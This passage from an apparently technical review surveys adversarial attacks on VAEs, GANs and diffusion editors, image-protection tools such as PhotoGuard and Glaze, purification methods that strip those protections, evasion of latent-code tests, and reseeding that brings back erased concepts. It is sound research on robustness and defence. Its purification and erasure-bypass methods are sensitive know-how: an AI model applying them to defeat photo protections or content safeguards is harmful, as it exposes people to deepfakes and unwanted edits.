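The likely reason is that the classifier has to assign a label to every possible latent code, including codes far from those of any real image. An attacker can fool it by pushing the code anywhere across a boundary. But the decoder draws a good 4 only from codes near those of real 4s. Kos and colleagues found that the classifier was sometimes confidently wrong about codes far from the training data, and that the decoder then failed to draw anything plausible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also suggests that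 the classifier is easier to fool than the generative model.

This comparison, which favours the generative model, is unusually fair because both kinds of model received the same latent codes from the same altered images.

### Are VAEs harder to fool than classifiers?

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, had independently found VAEs much harder to fool than classifiers. Their attack also works on the latent code, but it compares whole distributions instead of single codes. For an original image $x$ and a target $x_t$, it searches for a pixel change $d$ that minimises

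$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x+d)\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\big) + C\,\|d\|$$

The experiment used 25 pairs of images and tried 100 values of $C$ for each. Distortions as small as those typical of attacks on classifiers hardly changed the reconstructions. Moving a reconstruction closer to the target took a roughly proportional increase in distortion. A few hand-picked settings gave an input that still resembled the original and an output that approached the target, but a small extra distortion never suddenly switched the output to the target.

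Their explanation is that classifiers follow the same proportional rule internally, but the last step, which converts raw scores called logits into probabilities, obscures it. With two labels, the probability of the wrong one is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the wrong label's logit minus the right one's. If growing distortion raises $s$ steadily from −5 to 5, the probability rises from 27 to 73 per cent in the middle fifth of that range. An attacker only needs to pass 50 per cent to change the label, whereas a VAE's output has no such threshold.

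Tabacof and colleagues also tried attacking the output directly, but got only blur. Kos and colleagues thought this sounded like their VAE-loss attack, which they had found very successful. But their success rate on SVHN was only about 5%, which is closer to Tabacof's failure than their comment suggests.

Two of the same researchers later used a better measure in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018). The paper plots the distance between output and target against the distortion of the input, with both scaled from 0 to 1, and takes the area under the curve. An area near 0 means the attack reaches its target with almost no distortion, and an area near 1 means it fails. An attacker who faded the original into the target would score about 0.5 if the reconstruction faded at the same rate.

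A simple VAE scored 0.25 against the latent attack and 0.27 against an attack on the output, so both attacks did clearly better than fading. DRAW, a VAE that builds its picture over several steps and uses attention to choose where to draw, scored 0.95 against the latent attack but only 0.47 against the output attack. Testing with the latent attack alone would have made it look far safer than it was. Across all the models and three datasets, no attack reproduced its target convincingly without visibly changing the input.

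Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Kos and colleagues counted any reconstruction that belonged to the target class. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that a reconstruction can be the right digit and still look unlike the target image, and that the measure works only with labelled data. They were also stricter about the input. Of the 12 altered SVHN images Kos and colleagues show from their latent attack, 11 decode to a zero, but two of the altered images already look like zeros and two others can be read either way.

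The kitten scenario needs the stricter standard, because the receiver has to read a specific message without the sender noticing anything. The CelebA results come closest to meeting it. Most reconstructions resembled the target face, but the input images changed by an average of 8 or 9 per cent of the pixel range, which a careful sender would probably see.

### Does random sampling protect a VAE?

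A VAE normally decodes a random draw, $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, but Kos and colleagues mostly decoded the mean $\mu$. Tabacof and colleagues instead averaged 100 draws for each data point, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran 128 attacks for each. If the noise often moved an altered code away from the attacker's target, attacks on the mean would overstate the danger.

Sampling probably explains little, though. Kos and colleagues decoded some of their altered images with 1 and with 50 random samples, and the attack generally still worked. They judged the results by eye, so this comparison doesn't give a success rate. Tabacof and colleagues provide better evidence. They also attacked ordinary autoencoders, which involve no random draw, and found them only slightly easier to fool than VAEs. Even that small difference might come from the KL penalty during training rather than sampling.

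An attacker can also plan for the randomness. For two Gaussian codes, with $a$ for the altered image and $t$ for the target, the divergence in Tabacof's attack is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left( \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2 + (\mu_{a,j} - \mu_{t,j})^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} - 1 + \log\frac{\sigma_{t,j}^2}{\sigma_{a,j}^2} \right)$$

This is zero only when both the means and standard deviations match. A perfect attack would therefore give the altered image the same latent distribution as the target, and sampling would offer no protection.

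### GANs that take a picture as input

An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so an attacker can only change the latent code. The generator in an image-translation GAN takes a picture and returns a modified one, such as the same face with blond hair, so an attacker can alter the input picture instead. In *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked three of these models (CycleGAN, pix2pix and pix2pixHD) in response to DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The attacker in this case alters a photograph's pixels to protect it from whoever runs the generator.

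They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises a chosen score, repeats this many times, and never lets any pixel stray beyond a fixed limit. They tried two scores:

$$-\|G(x^*) - x\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|G(x^*) - G(x)\|^2$$

In a nullifying attack, raising the left-hand score makes the generator return the original photograph almost unchanged. Raising the right-hand score pushes the output away from what the generator would normally produce, until it is visibly broken. Both attacks worked on all three designs. A single set of pixel changes could nullify four CycleGAN models at once. Distorting all four was less effective, probably because each model needed changes in a different direction.

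The more obvious plan, lowering the discriminator's score for the output, failed. Yeh and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the discriminator's gradients reflect only subtle differences between real images and good fakes, so following them doesn't ruin the image.

They did not find the steady trade-off that Tabacof reported for VAEs. Raising the pixel limit could change the output abruptly. But their default limit was 0.2, a fifth of the full pixel range, and ruining an output image is easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

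Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, limited the input change to 0.05 and counted an attack as successful if it changed the output by more than a set amount, which they judged very noticeable. With 20 steps, they disrupted every image on StarGAN, CycleGAN and pix2pixHD, but only 35 per cent on GANimation, which changes facial expressions. Doubling the limit raised GANimation's rate to 94 per cent. They found that an opponent could undo much of the disruption by blurring the photograph first if the protector hadn't planned for it, so they designed changes that survived several kinds of blur.

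### The weak part of latent diffusion

These attacks still matter because many image editors contain a VAE. An editor built on latent diffusion has to encode the user's picture before the denoiser (the network that removes noise) can work on it. Someone who wants to spoil the edit can target either the encoder or the denoiser.

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, compared the encoder and denoiser under attack. One common attack uses PGD to maximise the denoiser's training loss, which is its error in predicting the added noise. The gradient of this loss reaches the pixels through the encoder. Xue and colleagues found that the latent code shifted by up to about ten times as much as the pixels, after normalising both. The spoiled edits also closely resembled what the decoder produced from the altered code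 without any denoising.

They then bypassed the encoder and ran PGD directly on the latent code, with a perturbation limit nearly ten times the usual pixel limit. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. So in the successful attacks, the denoiser seems to work properly on a code that already represents the wrong picture.

Another result from Xue and colleagues fits this explanation. Minimising the denoiser's loss, which should help the denoiser, also spoiled the edits by blurring them. Leaving the denoiser's derivative out of the gradient calculation halved the attack's memory use and doubled its speed without weakening it.

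In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) tested diffusion models that have no encoder and work directly on pixels. The table shows the FID of edited images before and after an attack; a higher FID means worse edits. The limits are in steps of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

| Model | Works on | Unaltered input | Limit 4/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent codes | 45 | 113 | 226 |
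| DiT | Latent codes | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

Xue and Chen argue that a pixel-space denoiser has learned to handle far larger random noise, so a small change to the input has little effect. These models also differ in their networks and training data, so the table alone can't prove that the encoder causes the difference in robustness. The direct attack on the latent code is better evidence because it allows a comparison between two ways of attacking the same model.

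Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, confirmed the result in a different setting, where someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of one person. Their attack became much weaker when they targeted the latent codes without using the encoder's gradients. They also traced altered images through the denoiser of a pixel-space model and found that the internal signals diverged in the middle of its upsampling half but came back together before the output. They suggest that the network's shortcut connections, which carry earlier signals forward, dilute the disturbance. The experiments were small, but their results agree with both earlier studies.

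### Protecting pictures by attacking the encoder

PhotoGuard, a 2023 tool that protects photographs from AI editing, relies on this weakness. Its encoder attack makes small, bounded changes to the pixels that move the photograph's latent code towards that of an unrelated image. This is essentially the latent attack of Kos and colleagues with an easier goal, because the edit only has to come out badly and the target doesn't have to be recognisable. A stronger version computes gradients through the whole editing process, but Xue and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to run.

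Glaze, also from 2023, protects artists from models that imitate their style. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it picks a target style that is moderately different from the user's, drawn from artists whose work is in the public domain. It generates a copy of the artwork in that style, then alters the original so that its features resemble the copy's, while keeping the visible change below a threshold set by the user. *DIA* (2025) notes that PhotoGuard attacks the diffusion model's own encoder, while Glaze attacks a separate feature extractor as a stand-in. Glaze therefore depends on the two networks responding to the same changes.

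Attacks on the encoder alone work less reliably on some newer editors. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested PhotoGuard's encoder attack on two of them, computing the changes separately for each editor's encoder. On FLUX.2, human judges rated 67 per cent of edits to unprotected pictures as successful in one benchmark, and PhotoGuard cut this to 9 per cent with a pixel limit of 16/255. On FIBO-Edit, it cut the rate only from 65 to 41 per cent, even with a limit of 32/255.

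Both editors use attention to look up details in the encoded picture throughout generation. VETO changes the pixels so that this attention spreads out and the editor can't pick out the right details. It cut the success rate to 2 per cent on FLUX.2 with a limit of 4/255, and to 22 per cent on FIBO-Edit with a limit of 8/255. These results qualify the claim that only the encoder is weak. The pixel changes still pass through the encoder, but an attack that targets how the generating network uses a reference picture can have a larger effect with smaller changes.

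### Removing the protection

Anyone who wants to misuse a protected picture can first try to remove the protection, a step called purification. Diffusion models are good at this. Xue and Chen built a purifier, PDM-Pure, from the pixel-space model DeepFloyd IF. It shrinks the picture, adds a little noise, removes the noise together with the protective changes, and enlarges the result. On pictures protected with AdvDM, a method that attacks the denoiser's loss, PDM-Pure lowered the FID of later edits from 297 to 161. Unprotected pictures scored 166, so no measurable protection remained.

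Simpler cleaning gave mixed results. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) cites work in which JPEG compression was enough to get past protections, but in Xue and Chen's tests compression lowered PhotoGuard's FID only from 375 to 359. Purifying with a latent diffusion model raised the FID to 385. This would be expected if the encoder is the weak part, since such a purifier must pass the picture through the same kind of encoder that the protection misleads.

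The changes that protect an image can even help an attacker remove them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* describes IMPRESS, which exploits the mismatch between a protected picture and its VAE reconstruction. Some mismatch is hard to avoid if the protection works by misleading the encoder. Glaze's changes form regular patterns that recur from image to image, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* notes that purifiers can learn to recognise and remove them.

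Yang and colleagues designed AntiPure to protect pictures against the purifier. It adds fine detail that the purifier controls poorly, and it distorts the purifier's estimate of how much noise is present. After purification and fine-tuning, generated faces scored 0.69 for similarity to the real person without protection, 0.64 with the best earlier method and 0.61 with AntiPure. The lower score is an improvement, but the person remains recognisable, and the protector needs white-box access to the purifier. Yang and colleagues say the main effect is visible artefacts that help people spot a fake.

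By 2026, ordinary image models could remove these protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to FLUX, three versions of Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o, with prompts such as "Denoise this image". They did this with no knowledge of how each protection worked. The method removed the protection across eight case studies, which also covered watermarks. It outperformed purpose-built tools such as LightShed, which learns from pairs of protected and unprotected pictures. More capable models generally removed protections better.

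Most of those models are latent diffusion models, the kind that failed as a purifier in the 2024 tests. Pleimling and colleagues think the encoder's compression helps by discarding faint noise. Both results can hold if a protection disrupts the encoder it was designed for but acts like ordinary noise on a different one. A protector can't know which model someone will use for cleaning.

New protections keep appearing, such as *SPIN* (October 2026), which optimises its changes over many slightly different runs of the editor so that they depend less on any one run. But a picture's owner has to choose a protection before publishing, while an attacker can save the file and wait for a better model. Even knowing the cleaning method in advance may not help. When Pleimling and colleagues included their own denoiser in the design of two protections, it still removed both. They recommend hiding the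 changes in an image's broad, low-frequency patterns, as the watermarking scheme VINE does. VINE held up better against denoising, but cropping 0.7 per cent of the image destroyed the watermark.

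## Evasion through the latent code

An attacker who can choose a generator's latent code may be able to make the generator produce a picture it was not meant to produce, without altering any image.

In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) described the first attack of this kind on GANs. They call an output an out-domain example if it almost certainly doesn't belong to the kind of data the model learned. The code that generates it is called an out-domain latent vector, and it has to pass for an ordinary random code.

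### Searching for the code

The attacker has white-box access to the generator and picks a target image $x_t$. The defender runs a statistical test on every code and refuses any that fail. An honest code is a list of $n$ independent draws from the same prior, usually a standard Gaussian, so the defender can check whether the $n$ numbers look like such draws. The attacker minimises

$$L(z) = d\big(x_t, G(z)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \Big( m_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j^{\,i} \Big)^2$$

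The first term is the distance between the target and the output, here the mean squared pixel error. The second penalizes differences between the code's moments and the prior's moments $m_i$. The code's moments are the averages of the first, second and higher powers of its numbers. For a standard Gaussian prior, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The weights $\omega_i$ set how much each difference counts. Pasquini and colleagues matched four moments for a Gaussian prior and six for a uniform one.

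The search starts from a code sampled from the prior. The attacker runs the generator, computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the code, and adjusts the code slightly to lower the loss. The attacker repeats these steps, keeping the generator's parameters fixed, until the output resembles the target.

Nothing in this loss keeps the code near its starting point. The defender never sees the original code and can only compare the altered code with the prior, although Sun and colleagues recommend in their survey keeping the code close to the original to avoid detection.

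### What the generators produced

Pasquini and colleagues made a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA faces produce images without faces, including a handwritten digit. When they moved gradually from an ordinary latent code to the digit's code, the starting face's dark hair and the reflection on its forehead deformed into the digit.

The attack was tested on smaller generators that make 32 × 32 images, using 128 target images from other datasets (written characters, faces, shoes and everyday objects). The table gives the root-mean-square pixel error as a percentage of the pixel range. All the generators in the table have a Gaussian prior.

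| Training set | 100-number code | 256-number code | 512-number code | 512 numbers, no moment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10.3 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| SVHN | 13.6 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 16.1 |

Longer codes gave better copies, probably because the search had more numbers to adjust. Even the longest code had only a sixth as many values as a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072. Pasquini and colleagues also list output size as a factor, but every generator in this comparison made images of the same size. They also varied the training set. The attack failed on the generator trained on coloured digits, and the error fell as the training images became more varied.

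Letting the defender choose the class of image didn't stop the attack. With a 512-number code, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.1 to 9.5 per cent, and the choice of class made little difference. One group of GANs, built on the ResNet design, resisted the attack. Pasquini and colleagues suspected that the architecture was the reason but didn't test this.

### What a test on the code can catch

Between 99 and 100 per cent of the attackers' codes passed the defender's test, which had a 5 per cent significance level. A legitimate code fails such a test one time in twenty, so the attackers' codes passed more often than legitimate ones should. A defender who saw many codes from the same user might notice that they fit too well, but couldn't conclude much from a single code.

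Checking the code's probability doesn't help either. For a standard Gaussian prior,

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

so only the code's length matters. A code for a face and a code for a digit are equally probable if they have the same length. The most probable code of all is a list of zeros, which an honest user would practically never draw. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found that Stable Diffusion produces a poor image from it.

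Moments also don't depend on the order of the numbers. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) optimised the starting noise of an image model to get more attractive pictures. Noise with the right moments could still contain patterns across its entries that spoiled the output. Hwang, Kim and Sung added a penalty on the power spectrum, which measures how strongly such patterns repeat. A defender could test the spectrum too, but an attacker could add the same penalty to the attack's loss.

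### Altering a VAE's code before decoding

When a VAE compresses pictures for transmission, someone between the encoder and the decoder can alter the code. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, tested two attacks of this kind. From a genuine code $z_0$, the attacker searches within a distance $\varepsilon$ for the code that does one of the following:

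$$\max_{\|z - z_0\| \le \varepsilon} \|\text{dec}(z) - \text{dec}(z_0)\|^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\|z - z_0\| \le \varepsilon} \|\text{dec}(z) - x_t\|^2$$

The left-hand attack degrades the reconstruction, and the right-hand one steers it towards a target. Lu and Chen ran ten steps of PGD on three kinds of VAE, with latent codes of 10 numbers for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 128 for CelebA. The left-hand attack made reconstructions worse on all three datasets as $\varepsilon$ grew. With an all-black target, the MNIST decoder returned almost entirely black images at $\varepsilon = 1$. This is a modest change because MNIST digits are mostly black already, and Lu and Chen show no pictures for other targets.

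$\varepsilon = 1$ is not especially small either. A random 10-number code has a length of about 3.2, so the attack could move the code by nearly a third of its typical length. Lu and Chen define the limit as a straight-line distance, but the update they give is the usual one for limiting each number separately. If they did limit each number separately, the code could have moved by as much as its typical length.

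They also conclude that deterministic autoencoders are more robust than VAEs. They measure robustness as the area under a curve of image similarity against $\varepsilon$, so higher is better. On MNIST, one deterministic model scored 0.203 and the matching VAE scored 0.183. On CelebA, the scores were 0.225 and 0.224. However, the same MNIST VAE has a score of 0.305 in another table in the paper, and this unexplained discrepancy is much larger than the difference between the two designs. Tabacof and colleagues had found VAEs slightly more robust when the attacker altered the image.

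Disentanglement means training a VAE so that each number in the code controls a separate property of the picture. Raising the weight on disentanglement from 1 to 50 lowered the robustness score from 0.084 to 0.074.

### Why the prior is a poor test for a VAE's codes

Unaltered GAN codes are all drawn from the prior, so a receiver should test codes against the prior. A VAE's encoder gives each picture its own Gaussian, and a receiver who doesn't have the picture can't know which Gaussian to test against. Only the mixture of codes from many pictures should resemble the prior, and in practice even the mixture doesn't match it exactly. A strict test against the prior would reject unaltered codes from unusual pictures, while a loose one would let altered codes through.

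The test is even weaker for short codes. The average of ten standard Gaussian draws has a standard deviation of 0.32, and moving a 10-number code by a straight-line distance of 1 changes its average by at most 0.32, which is hard to tell from chance. Some newer autoencoders, such as Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0, train without the KL loss, so there is no prior to test against. But when a VAE generates new samples from the prior, the test works as well as it does for a GAN.

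### Large changes that leave the picture alone

The attack also works in reverse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, looked for very different codes that give almost the same picture. They used StyleGAN, a face generator that first converts the random code into an intermediate code $w$, which controls the picture's style. Starting from $w_0$, they minimised

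$$\text{mean}\,|G(w) - G(w_0)| + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \varepsilon - \text{mean}\,|w - w_0|\big)$$

where $G$ here is the part of StyleGAN that turns $w$ into a picture. The first term keeps the picture the same, and the second pushes the code away until it has moved by $\varepsilon$. They began with a large $\lambda$, which turned the face into a different person, then lowered it so that the original face came back while the code stayed far away.

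The final pictures differed from the originals by an average of 0.049 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Two face-recognition systems still matched them to the same person. FaceNet gave a distance of 0.332 (below 1.2 is a match), and InsightFace gave a similarity of 0.923 (above 0.6 is a match). The text gives deviations above 150 per cent for the codes, but the table gives an average of 0.188, so how far they moved is less clear.

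Receiving the same face hardly harms a user, but the result is a problem for any defence that blocks known bad codes, since an attacker can look for a distant code with the same output. Rusanovsky and colleagues found something similar in Stable Diffusion. For two of their concepts, the codes that produced nearly the same picture had average cosine distances of 0.58 and 0.69, where unrelated codes would be about 1 apart.

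### Who can choose the code, and what they gain

Pasquini and colleagues imagine a website that generates pictures for its users, then stores and displays them. An attacker supplies a latent code that makes the site show something offensive. The researchers justify assuming white-box access by noting that such sites often use public models or run the generator on the user's device to reduce server load.

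If the user's device sends back a finished picture, however, the attacker can just send the offensive picture. Choosing the code helps the attacker only if the server accepts codes and runs the generator. The server could then avoid the problem by drawing the code itself or by accepting only a short random seed. A 32-bit seed gives the attacker about 4.3 billion random codes to choose from, but no way to adjust any of them. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest checking the output, as a stronger defence than testing the code.

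A communication link that carries only codes is a more convincing target. Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, consider an attacker who intercepts and replaces the code. One attack edits the code with a diffusion model. The other adjusts the code by gradient descent until CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, matches the decoded picture to a phrase such as "a photo of a tiger". They show convincing examples on four image compressors and say the altered codes are statistically hard to detect, but give no detection rates.

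Since Xi and Zhu assume that the encoder is public, an attacker on this link can encode any target picture and send that code, which will look genuine because it comes from the same encoder. This is easier than an optimised attack. Keeping the changes small, as Lu and Chen do, gains little because the receiver has no original for comparison. Xi and Zhu recommend authenticating the code. A standard cryptographic signature would stop both the substitution and the optimised attacks.

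### Adversarial starting noise in diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the starting noise serves as the latent code, but how much it matters depends on the sampler. A deterministic sampler always produces the same picture from the same noise and prompt, while other samplers inject fresh noise at each step. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) reports that pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when they shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they didn't. With the injected noise shared, changing the starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. An attacker who controls only the starting noise therefore has little influence over a sampler that injects noise. One-step models made by distillation are much more exposed, because they add no later noise and the attacker needs gradients through only one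 pass.

Much of the recent work concerns concept erasure, in which the owner fine-tunes a model so that it no longer generates something, such as a particular artist's style. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on six concepts. They ran the sampler backwards from a picture of the erased concept to find starting noise that would regenerate the picture. The copies typically had a pixel error of about 6 per cent or less, and the noise was often about as probable as noise recovered from ordinary photographs.

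Some researchers have regenerated pictures of erased concepts and concluded that the models still remember those concepts. But a GAN trained on faces can be made to draw a digit without ever having learned digits, so regenerating a picture doesn't prove that a model knows the concept. The researchers' method also needs the forbidden picture to begin with, which makes it more useful for auditing a model than for attacking it.

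Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* because they used only ordinary random noise. They took prompts that had produced nothing forbidden with a benchmark's fixed seed and changed the seed. The erased concept came back in up to 55 per cent of the pictures, depending on the erasure method. An attacker can exploit this just by trying again, since even a 10 per cent return rate would give a 90 per cent chance of seeing the concept at least once in 22 attempts. Concentrating the erasure training on noise that still produced the concept cut the return rate by 67 per cent on average across four methods.

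An attacker can also choose a generator's starting noise to fool another model. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) describes a search for noise that makes an image classifier mislabel the generated picture, with only minor visible changes. A filter that relies on such a classifier could then fail to flag the picture.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng et al., 2026) shows how an attacker could control the random noise that someone else's model uses. A malicious software package replaces the random number generator and leaves the model's files untouched. If the attacker knows the prompt, the victim gets exactly the picture the attacker prepared, because the noise, prompt and model are all the same. If the attacker doesn't know the prompt, the control is weak. At a common setting for how closely the model follows the prompt, the structural similarity to the attacker's picture was 0.22, compared with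 0.11 for properly random noise (1 means identical).

You et al. propose defending against the attack with a quantum random number generator or, as a cheaper option, the operating system's source of randomness. But malicious code with the access this attack needs could also overwrite the noise afterwards or replace the finished picture. Checking the installed software protects against all of these. The attack is also easier to notice than You et al. suggest, because a user who repeats a prompt will keep getting the same picture.

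## Making encoders and decoders harder to mislead

Most defences against altered inputs try to make the VAE smoother, so that a small change to the picture moves its latent code only a little, and a small change to the code alters the output only a little.

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, describe how training can produce something like a lookup table when the encoder adds almost no noise. Good reconstruction then requires only that each training picture has its own code, so unrelated pictures can end up side by side, and an attacker only has to nudge the code into the neighbouring entry. If the encoder adds noise, the decoder receives a slightly different code for the same picture each time, so it has to learn to draw similar pictures from nearby codes.

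### A limit on how far the output can move

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose an encoder stretches distances at most 5 times and a decoder at most 4 times. For any change $\delta$ to the picture,

$$\|\text{dec}(\text{enc}(x+\delta)) - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x))\| \le 4 \times 5 \times \|\delta\|$$

An input change of 0.1 can then move the output by at most 2. If the output must not move by more than 1, the guarantee covers only input changes up to 0.05. Larger changes may still be harmless, because the encoder may stretch changes most somewhere far from this picture, or in a direction that the decoder stretches less.

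This calculation leaves out the VAE's random draw. Two draws for the same unaltered picture give slightly different outputs, so a guarantee for a VAE that samples its codes has to be stated as a probability.

### Penalties on the latent code

The simplest way to smooth a VAE is to multiply the KL term in its training loss by a number $\beta$ greater than 1, which gives a β-VAE. The codes of different pictures then overlap more, but they also carry less of the information that the decoder needs. Willetts and colleagues instead increased the penalty on one part of the KL term, the total correlation:

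$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole training set, and $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of the code's $j$-th number. The total correlation is zero when the numbers are independent.

The total correlation penalty increases reconstruction error less than a larger KL term does, but the increase is still large. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, trained models with each penalty on MNIST. The squared reconstruction error was 579 for an ordinary VAE, 2,499 with $\beta = 10$ on the whole KL term, and 1,686 with $\beta = 10$ on the total correlation alone.

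Willetts and colleagues found that the robustness gained from the total-correlation penalty generally didn't come from better disentanglement, the penalty's original purpose. They credit the noisier, more overlapping codes. Lu and Chen had found that more weight on disentanglement made a VAE slightly less robust, but they altered the code directly, bypassing the encoder.

To recover some of the lost quality, Willetts and colleagues turned to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent code. Their first version gained no robustness. Its decoder read only the bottom layer, so they suspect that an attacker had to control only that layer. The version that worked, the Seatbelt-VAE, has a decoder that reads every layer. They tested it against an attacker who knew the design, adapting the latent attack to match the target's codes in all layers at once.

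With the heaviest penalty, the attacker's final loss on pictures of chairs and 3D faces rose about ten-million-fold. That number exaggerates the benefit because the loss is a KL divergence between codes, which divides squared distances by the encoder's variance. It can therefore be enormous without a similarly large difference between the pictures. The target's negative log-likelihood, which compares the output with the target picture, only about doubled.

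Willetts and colleagues also attacked classifiers that take the latent codes as input. On SVHN, the attack cut accuracy from 72 to 15 per cent with an ordinary VAE, but only from 78 to 57 per cent with the Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 57 to 16 per cent with the ordinary VAE and from 48 to 39 per cent with the Seatbelt-VAE, so without an attack it was nine points lower with the Seatbelt-VAE. The Seatbelt-VAE's reconstructions were comparable to an ordinary VAE's and often better.

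The single-layer version has less support. Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent improvement from the total-correlation penalty on three other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the similarity between reconstructions before and after an attack (1 means identical) was 0.59 for the ordinary VAE and 0.52 for the penalised one. Their attack pushed the code as far as possible in any direction instead of towards a target, so their finding may not contradict the earlier one.

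### Measuring robustness with r-robustness

To measure a VAE's robustness, somebody has to decide how much change in the output is too much. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call that distance $r$. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the encoder's mean and standard deviation and $\epsilon$ for random Gaussian noise, a VAE is $r$-robust to a change $\delta$ if

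$$\Pr\Big(\big\|\text{dec}\big(\mu(x+\delta) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon\big) - \text{dec}\big(\mu(x)\big)\big\| \le r\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In words, the altered picture's reconstruction is more likely than not to land within $r$ of the original one. The margin $R(x)$ is the size below which every change passes this test. For small changes, Camuto and colleagues prove that

$$R(x) \ge \frac{\min_j \sigma_j(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|}$$

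where $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction lands within $r$ when nobody has altered the picture, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. The Jacobian $J$ holds the rates at which the mean code changes with each pixel, so a small $\|J\|$ means a smooth encoder.

Suppose the smallest standard deviation is 0.5, $\|J\|$ is 5 and $p$ is 0.84. Then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1 and the margin is at least 0.1. Doubling the noise would double the margin if $p$ stayed the same, but noisier codes also scatter the reconstructions, which can lower $p$. If $p$ falls to 0.6, the guaranteed margin shrinks to 0.05 even with the doubled noise. Once $p$ falls to one half, the VAE fails the test on unaltered pictures.

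Camuto and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST with 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every standard deviation, and the margin grew with the noise. Raising $\beta$ also helped, because it both increased the encoder's noise and reduced its Jacobian, but too large a $\beta$ ruined the reconstructions. Penalising the Jacobian directly made the models worse at generating. To test the margins, they used a white-box attack that pushes the reconstruction as far as it can from the original. The attack did less damage to models with larger margins.

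The formula is exact only where the encoder is linear near the picture, and it assumes that the attack changes the mean code but not the noise. The experiments support that assumption, since most of the damage came through the mean. The threshold of one half is a bigger weakness in practice. An attack that succeeds 49 per cent of the time counts as a failure, though it would still be a serious risk to the receiver of the fake payment request. A user can require a higher probability that the attack fails, but the margin is then smaller.

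Adding the same noise everywhere also does not account for the decoder, which may be more sensitive to some codes than to others. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts the noise to the decoder's local sensitivity. The method targets random errors in diffusion sampling, so it is not evidence of protection against a deliberate attack.

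### VAEs with a certificate

Camuto and colleagues' margin depends on quantities that a developer can measure only after training. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) fixes the Lipschitz constants before training. The constants of a network's layers multiply, so a three-layer network with an overall constant of 5 can allow each layer to stretch distances by a factor of up to about 1.71. On every pass, the program adjusts each layer's weights so that they don't stretch distances, then scales the result by 1.71. The network also uses GroupSort, an activation function that never stretches distances.

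If the decoder's constant is $a$, the encoder's is $b$, and the noise $\sigma$ is fixed, then any change smaller than

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-c)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

leaves the output within $r$ with probability greater than $c$. (Barrett and colleagues also derive a second limit and use whichever is larger.) With no noise and $c = 0$, the formula reduces to $r/(ab)$, the simple calculation above.

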